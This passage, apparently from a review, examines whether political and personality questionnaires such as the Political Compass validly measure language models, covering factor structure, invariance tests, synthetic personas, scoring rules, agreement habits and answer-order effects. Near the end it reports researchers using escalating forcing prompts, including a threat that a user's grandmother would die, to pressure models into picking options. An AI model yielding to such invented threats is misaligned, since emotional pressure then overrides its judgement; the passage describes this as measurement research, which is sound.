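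Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion regulation, values, well-being and related subjects, one item per message. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the items by how strongly they related to that questionnaire's main factor. They then looked for principal components, the weighted sums of these scores that capture as much as possible of the differences between models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores and the second for 12.0%. If the 45 scores were unrelated, the first component would account for about 8% by chance with 50 models.

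Questionnaires on supposedly different subjects were therefore largely separating the models in the same way. To learn what the component reflected, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 of the items without seeing any model's answers. Items that describe an inner life tended to fall toward one end of the component, and items that make the respondent look good toward the other. Models seem to differ in how readily they claim experiences and give answers that make them look good. This explanation is partial, since six rated properties together explained only 22% of the variation in how items related to the component.

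The 47.1% figure is for scores on whole questionnaires, so it does not show whether the items of any one questionnaire form the expected factors. The researchers also kept only the main factor of each questionnaire, which discarded other differences between models that might have been less widely shared.

Much of this may not carry over to politics. A model can answer an item about economic globalisation without claiming a feeling, and the students' ratings of how far an item expresses a belief or judgement were almost unrelated to the component (a correlation of -0.05, though the students agreed less about this property). Social approval is a more plausible link. A model tuned to be agreeable might choose whichever answer sounds kinder, whether the item is about taxes or prisons. Its answers would then form a general factor that looked like ideology. This is a conjecture, but a researcher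 could not rule it out with a factor analysis of political answers without also having ratings of how socially approved each answer sounded.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested the structure of a Big Five questionnaire on a much larger set of 244 models from 49 families. The Big Five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness, which experts on personality tests usually treat as largely separate traits. In the models, four of the five collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only about 3% of the total variance in scores. Comparisons of base models with their tuned versions suggested that tuning had moved scores towards socially desirable traits, which fits Plisiecki and colleagues' reading of their component.

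The 3% figure probably does not hold for political scores. In the six rows quoted earlier from Sakhawat and colleagues' results, the models' average economic coordinates have a variance of about 5.7, while the variance between runs of the same model averages about 0.2, so about 96% of the variance lies between models. The 3% and 96% are shares of different totals, the six models are not a random sample, and using several prompt wordings would have added variance within each model. Even so, the Political Compass clearly separates some models from others. This does not show that its items form the expected factors, because a questionnaire can reliably separate models on a mixture of traits and answering habits.

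Factor analysis can be run on large samples of models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a factor pattern specified in advance, on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard of ability benchmarks. They found that some benchmark items were related in ways the shared factors did not explain. Models tuned from the same base are also not independent respondents, so 244 models from 49 families may provide much less information than 244 unrelated ones. However, models in the same family can still score very differently. On Plisiecki and colleagues' component, which ran from about -10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored -10.3.

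### One model under many personas

A researcher can create as many respondents as needed from a single model by assigning it personas. The variance then comes from the persona descriptions and from how the model turns them into answers. A factor found this way reflects how the model portrays differences between people, and is only weak evidence of how the model answers without a persona.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran the first detailed test, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 under 100 personas, each describing a fictional person in a few short sentences, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. They had first tried without personas, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the two GPT models, but most items showed no variance.

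With personas, the answers varied, but the variance did not have the expected factor structure. The table gives the CFI for three factor models when each item came in a separate conversation. The first two columns are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
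| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

None of these figures, including those for people, reaches the usual standard of 0.95, and the last human figure comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. With one factor per trait, the fit for GPT-4 was almost as good as for people. When Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into its three facets (for extraversion, sociability, assertiveness and energy), the fit improved for people and worsened for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the fit for people close to acceptable, but the calculation failed for the models. The exact figures for the models are less certain because a hundred questionnaires is a small sample for 60 items.

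Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, gave a much more favorable result in the same data. It averaged 0.90 for GPT-4, well above the usual minimum of 0.70. Alpha rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them, whatever produces that correlation, so a high alpha for a political questionnaire would not show that its items measure one political trait either.

Sühr and colleagues could not run a multi-group test, because comparing loadings and intercepts makes sense only after the factor model fits each group separately. The three language models they tested are now old, and their result concerns personality. Personality is in one respect an easy case, because the designers of the BFI-2 chose its items partly for forming five clear factors in people. The Political Compass, by contrast, assigns its statements to two axes using an unpublished scoring rule.

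The closest evidence for political attitudes is from Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*. They had 28 models answer 52 attitude items under demographic personas and compared the results with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. For each model and for the survey, they estimated polychoric correlations between every pair of items, which treat ordered answers as rough readings of a continuous opinion. They then measured what political scientists call constraint, how far a person's view on one issue predicts their views on others, using several measures including the share of variance that the first principal component explains.

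This share depends on how strongly the items correlate. For example, if all 52 items correlated at 0.1 with one another, the first component would explain (1 + 51 × 0.1) / 52, or about 12%, of the variance. If they correlated at 0.3, it would explain about 31%.

Across the 28 models, the personas' beliefs were substantially more constrained than people's. They also lacked much of the smaller-scale structure that remains in human answers after the main dimension is accounted for. When Barrie and Cerina held the persona traits constant, constraint fell far more in the simulated answers than in the survey. When a model is given only a person's demographic details, those few details drive all 52 answers. People with identical demographic details still differ, for reasons that link some of their opinions and not others.

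Tighter correlations do not by themselves refute measurement invariance. If the simulated respondents were simply more spread out along a left-right trait than real ones, correlations would rise even if the loadings were identical. The missing secondary structure is stronger evidence of a difference, because it suggests that some of the dimensions on which people vary are absent or very weak in the simulated answers. This matters for questionnaires that report separate economic and social axes, because if a model links the two more closely than people do, the model's score on the second axis adds less information than it seems to.

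Other researchers have found the same excess of consistency. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* relates it to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most people's political beliefs are only loosely connected, and that tight connections are found mainly among the politically engaged.

The same paper (2026) also cites contrary evidence that models predict the average association between pairs of attitudes fairly well. Models seem to reproduce the direction of a relationship more easily than its strength.

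*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built synthetic respondents from the profiles of real European Social Survey participants and had them answer 15 attitude questions. Their answers varied along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real participants, and only weakly matched those of the individuals they were based on. The synthetic answers were close to the average expected of people with the same characteristics, and personal values influenced them especially strongly.

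*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), the broadest psychometric audit of synthetic respondents, used workplace questionnaires. It had 37 models imitate Lithuanian employees, using profiles from a survey in which 263 people answered 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement and performance. It combined six kinds of similarity to the human data, including correlations, reliability and factor structure, into one score. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical procedure fitted to other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the imitated employees scored 0.89.

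Their check on factor structure is useful for anyone who plans a similar test on political items. Tucker's phi compares two sets of loadings, *a* and *b*:

*φ* = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ*aᵢ*² × Σ*bᵢ*²)

A phi of 1 means the loadings are proportional. When all loadings are positive, however, phi is high almost regardless of their pattern. Loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in one group and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in another give a phi of 0.86, although the strongest item in the first group is the weakest in the second. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items many times to see what phi would be by chance. On the work engagement scale, 10 of the 37 models did no better than the shuffled versions.

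The synthetic employees also used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation of each respondent's answers averaged 0.79, against 1.19 for people. Neither an instruction to avoid such biases nor examples of real employees' answers closed the gap with the human data. These results come from work psychology, but the greater constraint that Barrie and Cerina found suggests that the problem remains in politics, which could be easier for models because they have read so much about it.

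### Simulated answers that pass the tests

Some simulated data do pass invariance tests. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies in which GPT-4o mini imitated about 300 British people, and compares its answers with those of about 300 real people. The researchers gave each simulated person an age and gender, and in three of the studies an ethnicity. Two of the scales, on awareness of climate change and confidence with digital technology, already existed. The researchers built the other two, on shame and anxiety about AI, from simulated answers before testing them on people.

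The study compared real respondents with simulated ones, and simulated men with simulated women. The table gives the CFI at each level of invariance.

| Scale | Comparison | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate awareness | Real and simulated | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 |
| | Simulated men and women | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 |
| Digital confidence | Real and simulated | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 |
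| | Simulated men and women | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| AI shame | Real and simulated | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| | Simulated men and women | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| AI anxiety | Real and simulated | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| | Simulated men and women | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

Between simulated men and women, three scales clearly pass the configural and metric tests, and the two AI scales also pass the scalar test. But a model could pass these tests even if it answered nothing like people do. If a researcher split 300 simulated respondents into two groups at random, the loadings and intercepts would agree apart from chance, because one model had produced both groups by the same process. A split by gender is close to a random split if gender has little effect on the model's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that changing only the gender in a profile moved their models' answers by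 0.06 of a human standard deviation, compared with 0.49 for changing the person's role at work.

The comparison with real people is a harder test. Cipriani and colleagues accepted scalar invariance for both AI scales, although the drop in fit for AI shame was 0.011, just over the usual limit of 0.010. The digital confidence scale exceeded that limit at the metric stage. The climate scale, the only one on a politically contested subject, failed at the first stage. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that politicised or misleading text in the training data may have contributed, but the scale also had fewer answer options than the others. One failed scale does not show that political subjects are harder for models, but the evidence for equivalence so far comes from scales on other subjects.

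Passing an invariance test with people also doesn't show that a model can reproduce individual answers. For people of the same age and gender, real and simulated scores had correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.35 on the digital scale and close to zero on the other three scales. The variances of real and simulated scores clearly differed on all four scales. Cipriani and colleagues discuss the objection that it is a category error to treat randomness in one model's output as differences between individuals. Demographic details in the prompt add some real variation, but only for traits related to those details.

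The test compares real people with GPT-4o mini answering as a persona, such as a 60-year-old woman from Britain, but not with the model answering without one. Even perfect agreement between people and personas would therefore not place the model itself on the human scale.

### The missing test on political items

No published study appears to have put a political questionnaire through a full multi-group factor or DIF test with language models as respondents. A related paper, *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), fits an item response model to a 105-item political inventory. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compare people with six chatbots on a chemistry test and an entrance exam, where every item has a right answer. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2026) examines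 scales of sexism, racism and morality, which are close to political attitudes. It finds them moderately reliable across changes of item and prompt, but this tests stability, not whether loadings and intercepts are equal. The wider literature on psychological profiles is of limited help. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which covers 56 models, leaves open whether its results on personality and risk extend to other domains.

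Bernardelle and colleagues justify using the Political Compass by citing Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on different political tests. This supports a claim about direction, but the tests' items can still work differently across languages or formats. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that the official translations of the Political Compass may not be psychometrically identical, and that their main design cannot separate a translation's effect from the model's behaviour.

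Research on people offers an example of the missing test. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) compares Black and White Americans on questions about the qualities they value in children, a common indirect measure of authoritarianism. The loadings were equal across groups but the thresholds were not, so the comparison of the groups' trait means relied on partial invariance.

The most practical invariance test for language models would treat each model as a respondent and each language or answer format as a group. Every model would answer the same items in both conditions, so the researcher would need to account for the relationship between a model's two answers to each item. Cipriani and colleagues cite a common guideline of ten respondents per item. By that standard, the 18 economic statements of the Political Compass would need 180 models, and the social ones would need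 more than 400. Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models would be enough for the economic axis, unless similarities between models in the same family reduced the effective number below 180.

Such a study could give every item to every model, whereas surveys of people often lack the shared items that an invariance test needs. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) combines political surveys from 155 countries but reports no formal invariance test across survey programmes, because no item appears in all of them to anchor a common scale. Researchers studying models would still need evidence from outside the answers to tell whether any of the shared items is free of DIF.

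Unused answer options are a more serious obstacle. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), people chose the lowest of four options in 21.5% of their answers on one subscale, while simulated respondents chose it in 0.18%. On three items the simulated respondents never chose it, and the calculation of the thresholds between options failed. If models almost never strongly disagree with a political statement, researchers cannot estimate the threshold between "strongly disagree" and "disagree". When a model exposes its answer probabilities, a researcher could use the probability of each option instead of the chosen answer, which gives some information even about options the model rarely picks. Many of the best-known commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so a study that relied on the probabilities would leave out some of the models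 people most want to compare.

A comparison with the public would also need human answers to the same items. The General Social Survey and the World Values Survey suit this better than the Political Compass because they already have answers from national samples.

Comparing two named models is harder. Ranking them requires only invariance between models, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate question from invariance between models and people. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 are one respondent each, and a group of one has no trait variance from which to estimate a loading. A researcher could compare whole families, such as models built on Llama and models built on another base, if each family had enough members. To compare two individual models, the researcher would have to assume that both follow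 the same loadings and intercepts as the larger set, and could check only whether either model's pattern of answers was unusual for its score.

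## How scoring rules and answer habits produce a political position

A factor test of a political questionnaire needs a large sample of models, but a researcher can test the questionnaire's scoring rule without any models by submitting invented answers and recording the resulting coordinates. Debevc and colleagues did this with the Political Compass. Their results can be used to work out where the test would place a model that agreed with every statement, always picked the first option or answered at random.

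### The scoring rule of the Political Compass

Debevc and colleagues generated 372 complete sets of random answers, entered them on the test's website and recorded the coordinates. They fitted a linear regression to 322 of the sets to estimate how many points each answer to each statement adds. The regression predicted the coordinates of the other 50 sets with a typical error of about 0.003 points on the scale from -10 to +10. The close fit confirms that no combination of answers adds extra points.

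No statement counts on both axes, and only one, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, counts on neither. Debevc and colleagues tried all four answers to it by hand, and the coordinates did not change. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social statements. Apart from the monopoly statement, the two versions differ on a single item. A statement's subject does not always determine its axis. Bernardelle and colleagues count 14 statements about the economy, but 18 affect the economic score.

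Changing an answer from one extreme option to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, with a range of 0.75 to 1.38 across statements. The same change moves the social score by 0.47 points on average, with a range of 0.36 to 0.57. Both axes run from -10 to +10 because the 18 economic statements and the 43 social statements each add up to about 20 points (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47). The economic score depends more on each answer because it has fewer statements and each carries more weight.

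The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the spacing between the options. Picking among the four options at random gives an economic score with a variance of 3.91. Evenly spaced options would give a variance of only about 3.1, so "agree" and "disagree" must lie further from the middle than even spacing would put them. If the points are symmetrical, "agree" and "disagree" are each worth about 0.35 points and the "strongly" options about 0.55. Changing "disagree" to "agree" therefore moves the economic score by about 0.7 points, while changing "agree" to "strongly agree" moves it by only about 0.2.

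GPT-4o's economic score was -2.8 in one study and -5.7 in the other. Four statements on which the model agreed in one study and disagreed in the other would be enough to explain the gap.

Researchers who score answers with their own software usually start from a table of raw points. Levy Yeyati and colleagues took theirs from the ChatGPT study by Motoki and colleagues, along with two formulas:

economic score = sum of economic points / 8 + 0.38

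social score = sum of social points / 19.5 + 2.41

The constants correct for raw points that are not centred on zero. If the software gives unanswered items no points, a model that refused every item would score +0.38 and +2.41, which would look like a mildly authoritarian position. Leaving twenty social items unanswered would raise the social score by about 1.1 points compared with answering them at random. Levy Yeyati and colleagues lost only nine of 3,720 planned answers, so this problem does not threaten their scores. The risk is greater where the number of unusable answers depends on the language. Gurgurov and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave very few unusable answers in English but many in Russian and Spanish.

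### The same answer to every statement

Psychometricians guard against habitual agreement by balancing a questionnaire's keying, so that agreement counts towards one end of the scale on half the items and towards the other end on the rest. The economic axis of the Political Compass is balanced, with nine statements keyed each way, but the social axis has 12 keyed one way and 31 the other.

Suppose a model strongly agrees with everything. Each answer moves the score by half of that statement's span. On the economic axis, the nine moves to the left and the nine to the right cancel out. On the social axis, 12 of the moves cancel and 19 remain, which gives

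(31 − 12) × 0.47 / 2 ≈ 4.5 points.

Debevc and colleagues report 4.36, slightly less because the statements do not all have the same span. A model whose answers have no political content could therefore score almost halfway from the centre to one end of the social axis.

The paper appears to have the direction of this shift backwards. It gives a social score of +4.36, on the authoritarian side, to a model that always strongly disagrees. But most of the social statements express an authoritarian view, such as that a one-party state has advantages or that justice means "an eye for an eye". Törnberg and Schimmel, who coded the statements separately, also found that agreement counts towards the right more often than towards the left. Other results in Debevc and colleagues' paper fit this reading. When one of their prompts told models to accept each statement's premise, agreement rose most on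 statements about racial superiority, one-party rule and astrology, and the social score moved in the authoritarian direction in all 12 model variants tested. Constant strong disagreement should therefore score about -4.4 and constant strong agreement about +4.4.

| Answer pattern | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "strongly agree" | about 0 | about +4.4 |
| Always "agree" | about 0 | about +2.4 |
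| Always "disagree" | about 0 | about -2.4 |
| Always "strongly disagree" | about 0 | about -4.4 |
| Random | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| The most left-libertarian answer every time | about -10 | about -10 |

With the corrected sign, a habit of disagreeing could also explain the libertarian scores that most models get. So could a preference for the first option, since researchers often list "strongly disagree" first. Both habits would have pushed scores toward the authoritarian end if the printed sign had been right, which would have made the libertarian scores more convincing.

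Törnberg and Schimmel argue that habitual agreement pushes scores to the right, so models that still score on the left give stronger evidence of a lean. This works only if models tend to agree, and only on the social axis, because agreement has almost no net effect on the economic one. All seven models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. That does not establish a habit of disagreeing. A perfectly consistent left-libertarian would agree with 21 of the 61 scored statements and disagree with 40, so a real lean would also produce some excess of disagreement.

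A partial habit of agreeing has a smaller effect. If a model with no views agreed with 60% of the statements and disagreed with 40%, using strong and mild options equally often, its social score would be about +0.7.

Under the scoring rule, a model that disagrees with every statement can't score below about -4.4 on the social axis. All the models in the earlier table except Command R scored lower, so disagreeing with everything can't fully explain their scores. A model with a strong habit of disagreeing could still reach -6, however. The 31 authoritarian statements alone can contribute up to about -7.3, so the model could reject all of them and most of the 12 libertarian ones. Only a score below -7.3, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's -7.8, requires a model to agree with the libertarian statements on balance.

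### Random answers and the centre

Random answers average out to zero on both axes, but a single run can land well away from the centre. The standard deviation is about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so a random respondent will score beyond -2 or +2 on the economic axis in roughly a third of runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviations to about 0.6 and 0.4. If a researcher reads the answer probabilities directly and the model gives each option 25%, the score is exactly zero.

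Answers can be arbitrary even when they don't vary from run to run. Some quirk of wording might tip each answer one way, and the model would then repeat it every time. Ten runs would agree closely on a meaningless coordinate, so a small scatter between runs does not rule out arbitrary answers. The results across models do rule them out, because arbitrary answers would put about a quarter of models in each quadrant, and Sakhawat and colleagues found 25 of 26 in the same one. The models are not fully independent, but their shared quirks would have to align very closely to produce that result.

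As Gemma 3 1B showed, a score near zero need not come from mild answers. It kept choosing one of the two "strongly" options on about three quarters of the statements even when Debevc and colleagues told it to answer as a centrist. Gemma 3 27B did become milder under that instruction, without changing sides on many statements. Its share of "strongly" answers fell from about 60% by default to 21% on the economic axis and 26% on the social axis, but most of its answers still pointed to the left and towards the libertarian end.

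### Position and letter preferences

Language models can pick an option because of its position in the list or its letter label. If the layout never changes, a model that always picks the first option gives the same answer to every statement, which produces the result shown in the table above. Debevc and colleagues therefore presented the options in four layouts and averaged the answers.

| Layout | Options from top to bottom | If the model always picks the top option | If the model always picks A |
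|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A strongly disagree … D strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly disagree |
| Wording reversed | A strongly agree … D strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly agree |
| Letters reversed | D strongly disagree … A strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly agree |
| Both reversed | D strongly agree … A strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly disagree |

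In each of the last two columns, both extreme answers appear twice, so the average is zero. The first two layouts would be enough to cancel a preference for either the top option or the letter A. The other two let a researcher tell these preferences apart, because the top option and the letter A then lead to different answers.

Averaging over the layouts does not reduce the effect of a habit of agreeing, because "agree" means the same thing in every layout. It also does not recover an opinion masked by a preference for certain answer positions. A model that always picks the top option scores zero after averaging, and that score is not evidence about its politics.

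The scoring rule applied after averaging also affects the result. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* averages each option's probability over two answer orders, then scores only the most likely option. Suppose a model gives the first option shown 90% when it is "strongly disagree" and 86% when it is "strongly agree", and gives the opposite extreme 2% each time. The averages are 46% for "strongly disagree" and 44% for "strongly agree". Scoring only the most likely option turns this two-percentage-point difference into a full "strongly disagree", worth about half a point on the economic axis. Weighting every option by its probability, as Debevc and colleagues do, gives a contribution close to zero. Scoring only the most likely option can therefore make a model with a strong preference for the first option shown and a weak opinion appear strongly partisan.

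### Separating a trait from a habit

Questionnaires with items keyed in both directions allow researchers to estimate the habit of agreeing or disagreeing. Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff do this in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They describe an answer as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*,

where *m* is the midpoint of the answer scale, *θ* is the trait and *ε* is random error. The keying *k* is +1 if agreement indicates more of the trait and -1 if it indicates less. The response bias *b* raises or lowers every answer regardless of what the item says. Averaging over items removes most of the error and leaves

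- mean answer to items keyed +1: *F* = *θ* + *b*
- mean answer to items keyed -1: *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The trait enters the two means with opposite signs and the bias enters both with the same sign. Subtracting one mean from the other therefore isolates the trait, and adding them isolates the bias:

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

*b* = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

An invented example shows how this would work on the social axis of the Political Compass. The options are numbered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so the midpoint is 2.5. A model averages 1.6 on the 31 authoritarian statements and 2.8 on the 12 libertarian ones. Its trait estimate is 2.5 + (1.6 − 2.8) / 2 = 1.9, which is 0.6 below the midpoint and therefore libertarian. Its bias is (1.6 + 2.8) / 2 − 2.5 = −0.3, a mild tendency to disagree.

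Ordinary scoring would reverse the answers to the libertarian statements and average all 43, which gives 1.77, or 0.73 below the midpoint. In this example, the model's answer habit accounts for 0.13 of that difference, or about 18% of its apparent lean. The 0.13 is the bias multiplied by (31 − 12) / 43. On the economic axis, the multiplier is (9 − 9) / 18 = 0, so the same habit would add nothing.

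Meyer and colleagues applied their method to a personality questionnaire of 300 items, comparing 56 instruction-tuned models with 20,993 people. If differences between respondents come mainly from the trait, those who score high on one set of items should score low on the other, and the two means should correlate negatively. If the differences come mainly from bias, the correlation should be positive. With the error averaged away, it equals

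*ρ* = (variance of bias − variance of trait) / (variance of bias + variance of trait),

and rearranging this gives the bias's share of the variance as (1 + *ρ*) / 2. For neuroticism, the correlation was -0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so the shares were 9% and 84%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance among people and 81% to 90% among models.

Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number. Without them, the correlations among models were still between 0.55 and 0.74, which corresponds to shares of 78% to 87%.

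Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, which counts against explaining the bias by a general eagerness to please. The bias was only weakly related to model size among open-weight models. Proprietary models were less biased, but Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still got noticeably different profiles from the two sets of items.

This kind of bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. When all items are keyed the same way, a respondent who habitually agrees gives high answers to all of them and one who habitually disagrees gives low answers, so the items correlate. In a balanced questionnaire, the researcher reverses half the answers before scoring, so the bias lowers the correlation between items of opposite keying by about as much as it raises the correlation between items of the same keying. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, the average correlation between items in models'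 answers fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = -0.95). The relationship was weaker in people's answers (r = -0.41). Models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, but their consistency was near zero on balanced ones. The social axis of the Political Compass falls between these extremes, with 28% of its statements keyed against the majority.

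The bias shares describe the differences between models, not the average position of all models. If all 56 models held the same strongly left-wing view and differed only in how readily they agreed with statements, the bias share would be 100%. Findings of this kind therefore cast much more doubt on rankings of models than on claims about which way models lean. The instruments also measured personality and attitudes to risk, and the bias share could be much lower for political items, which are not about an inner life.

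### Agreement at the level of single statements

Debevc and colleagues came closest to running a political version of this test. For each statement, they took the model's most likely answer and recorded whether it was left-leaning or, on the social axis, libertarian. They fixed these directions in advance, based on earlier studies.

On the social axis, a simple count of libertarian answers would be misleading, because a model that disagreed with everything would give the libertarian answer to 31 of the 43 statements, or 72%. The score is therefore the average of two shares, one for the 31 statements where disagreeing is the libertarian answer and one for the 12 where agreeing is. A model that always disagrees gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%. A model that answers at random also gets 50%, as does one that picks answers by their position or letter, once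 the four layouts are combined.

The table gives the results without a persona, averaged over 300 combinations of prompt wording, language and other features.

| Model | Left-pointing answers, economic axis | Libertarian-pointing answers, social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
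| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Gemma 3 1B's share of left-pointing answers is exactly at chance, and it stayed there under every persona. In both model families the share rises with each increase in size, and the largest models give left-pointing answers to about 12 or 13 of the 18 economic statements. Neither random answers nor answer habits can raise the share above one half, so something about the statements must be affecting the answers.

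With a share of 0.70, the Gemma model's default answers are better described as a clear tendency than as a consistent ideology. The remaining 30% are not necessarily errors, because few left-leaning people would give the left-wing answer to all 18 statements. When told to answer as a left-libertarian, the same model reached 0.84 on the economic axis and 0.94 on the social axis, so it could recognise the left-libertarian answer to most statements but gave it less often by default.

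One persona shows especially clearly that models respond to content. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, the seven models above the smallest moved to the left on the economic axis, with an average share of 0.74, but only 48% of their answers on the social axis were authoritarian. The models had not refused to play the part, since a search of the written answers from a separate chat experiment found explicit refusals in only 0.04% of cases. One answer rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. A habit of agreeing or disagreeing cannot produce this pattern, because the keying correction removes the effect of such a habit. The pattern does raise a doubt about the social axis, which may mix support for state power with views on race and punishment that a left-wing authoritarian need not hold.

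### How much of the lean is habit

On the economic axis, the lean comes almost entirely from content. The statements are balanced, so a habit of agreeing, disagreeing or preferring the first option has a net effect close to zero. If anything, a strong habit would hide a lean. In Meyer and colleagues' formula, bias and trait add up without limit, but a real answer scale stops at "strongly disagree", and a model that always picked this option would score zero on economics whatever its views. An economic score near zero, such as Grok 4's -0.4, is therefore harder to interpret than a score of -5.

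A habit of agreeing can contribute to the social score, and older results allow a rough estimate of how much. Sühr and colleagues measured the tendency to agree on a 50-item personality questionnaire with a five-point answer scale. Their measure, which is twice the *b* in Meyer and colleagues' formula, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, against an average close to zero in a sample of about a million people. The corresponding values of *b* are 15% and 37.5% of the distance from the midpoint to the end of the scale. Biases of that size would shift the social score on the Political Compass by about 0.7 and 1.7 points. This estimate assumes that a model has the same habit with political statements as with personality items, which nobody has shown.

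Those three models tended to agree with statements, which would have made them look more authoritarian than their answers to the content warranted. An equally strong habit of disagreeing would add to a model's libertarian lean. Even the larger shift would account for little more than a quarter of GPT-5's social score of -6.1. The results for single statements also suggest that such habits do not account for most of the social lean, since the largest Gemma and Qwen models lean as clearly on the social axis as on the economic one after the correction for keying. However, Debevc and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so the evidence for the best-known commercial models is indirect.

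A shift of one or two points can change how models rank. On the social axis, Sakhawat and colleagues put GPT-5 at -6.1, Grok 4 at -5.8 and Claude 4 Sonnet at -5.5. Small differences in how readily the three models disagree with statements could produce that order or reverse it, and researchers would not detect this by repeating the test. They could check by publishing each model's average on the 12 libertarian and the 31 authoritarian statements separately, using the answers they already have.

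## Forced choice, free answers and changes of wording

A model's habit of agreeing or disagreeing may depend on how a researcher asks. Some prompts require a single digit, some list the options without requiring the model to pick one, and some ask for an essay. In an invariance test, each format is a group, and the same models answer in every format.

If a new format moves every model two points to the left, the differences between models stay the same, so metric invariance can hold, but scalar invariance fails. If the new format halves the distance between left-wing and right-wing models, the loadings have changed and metric invariance fails too. If answers about taxes and trade unions no longer vary together, even configural invariance fails. Nobody appears to have tested invariance across formats on political items, so the available evidence is about shifted scores, reversed answers and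 changes in how far apart respondents are.

### When models do not pick an option

Of the 12 early studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed for *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, ten used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four options. Only three tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt.

In January 2024, the same team gave the Political Compass to ten models at temperature 0. The prompt listed the four options but did not tell the model to choose. Two versions of Mistral 7B picked exactly one option for 76% and 71% of the statements, Llama 2 13B for 45%, and Llama 2 7B for 6.5%. Three of the four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions never picked exactly one option, and the fourth did so for one statement.

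In a sample of 100 of these invalid answers, only 6% were plain refusals. Although 95% included a remark that the model could not hold opinions, 63% also gave arguments for both sides and 22% gave arguments for one side. Most of the answers therefore had political content that the four options could not record.

The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral version gave a valid answer every time. The GPT-3.5 versions did so at least 81% of the time, while the GPT-4 versions hardly ever complied. Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The same forcing prompt can produce a complete questionnaire from one model and a nearly empty one from another.

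Even complete questionnaires changed with the wording. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the opening question on the two models that answered most reliably. These are the two most distant results for each model:

| Model | Wording | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | asks for its "perspective" | -3.6 | -5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | asks how it "perceives" the statement | -6.0 | -3.5 |
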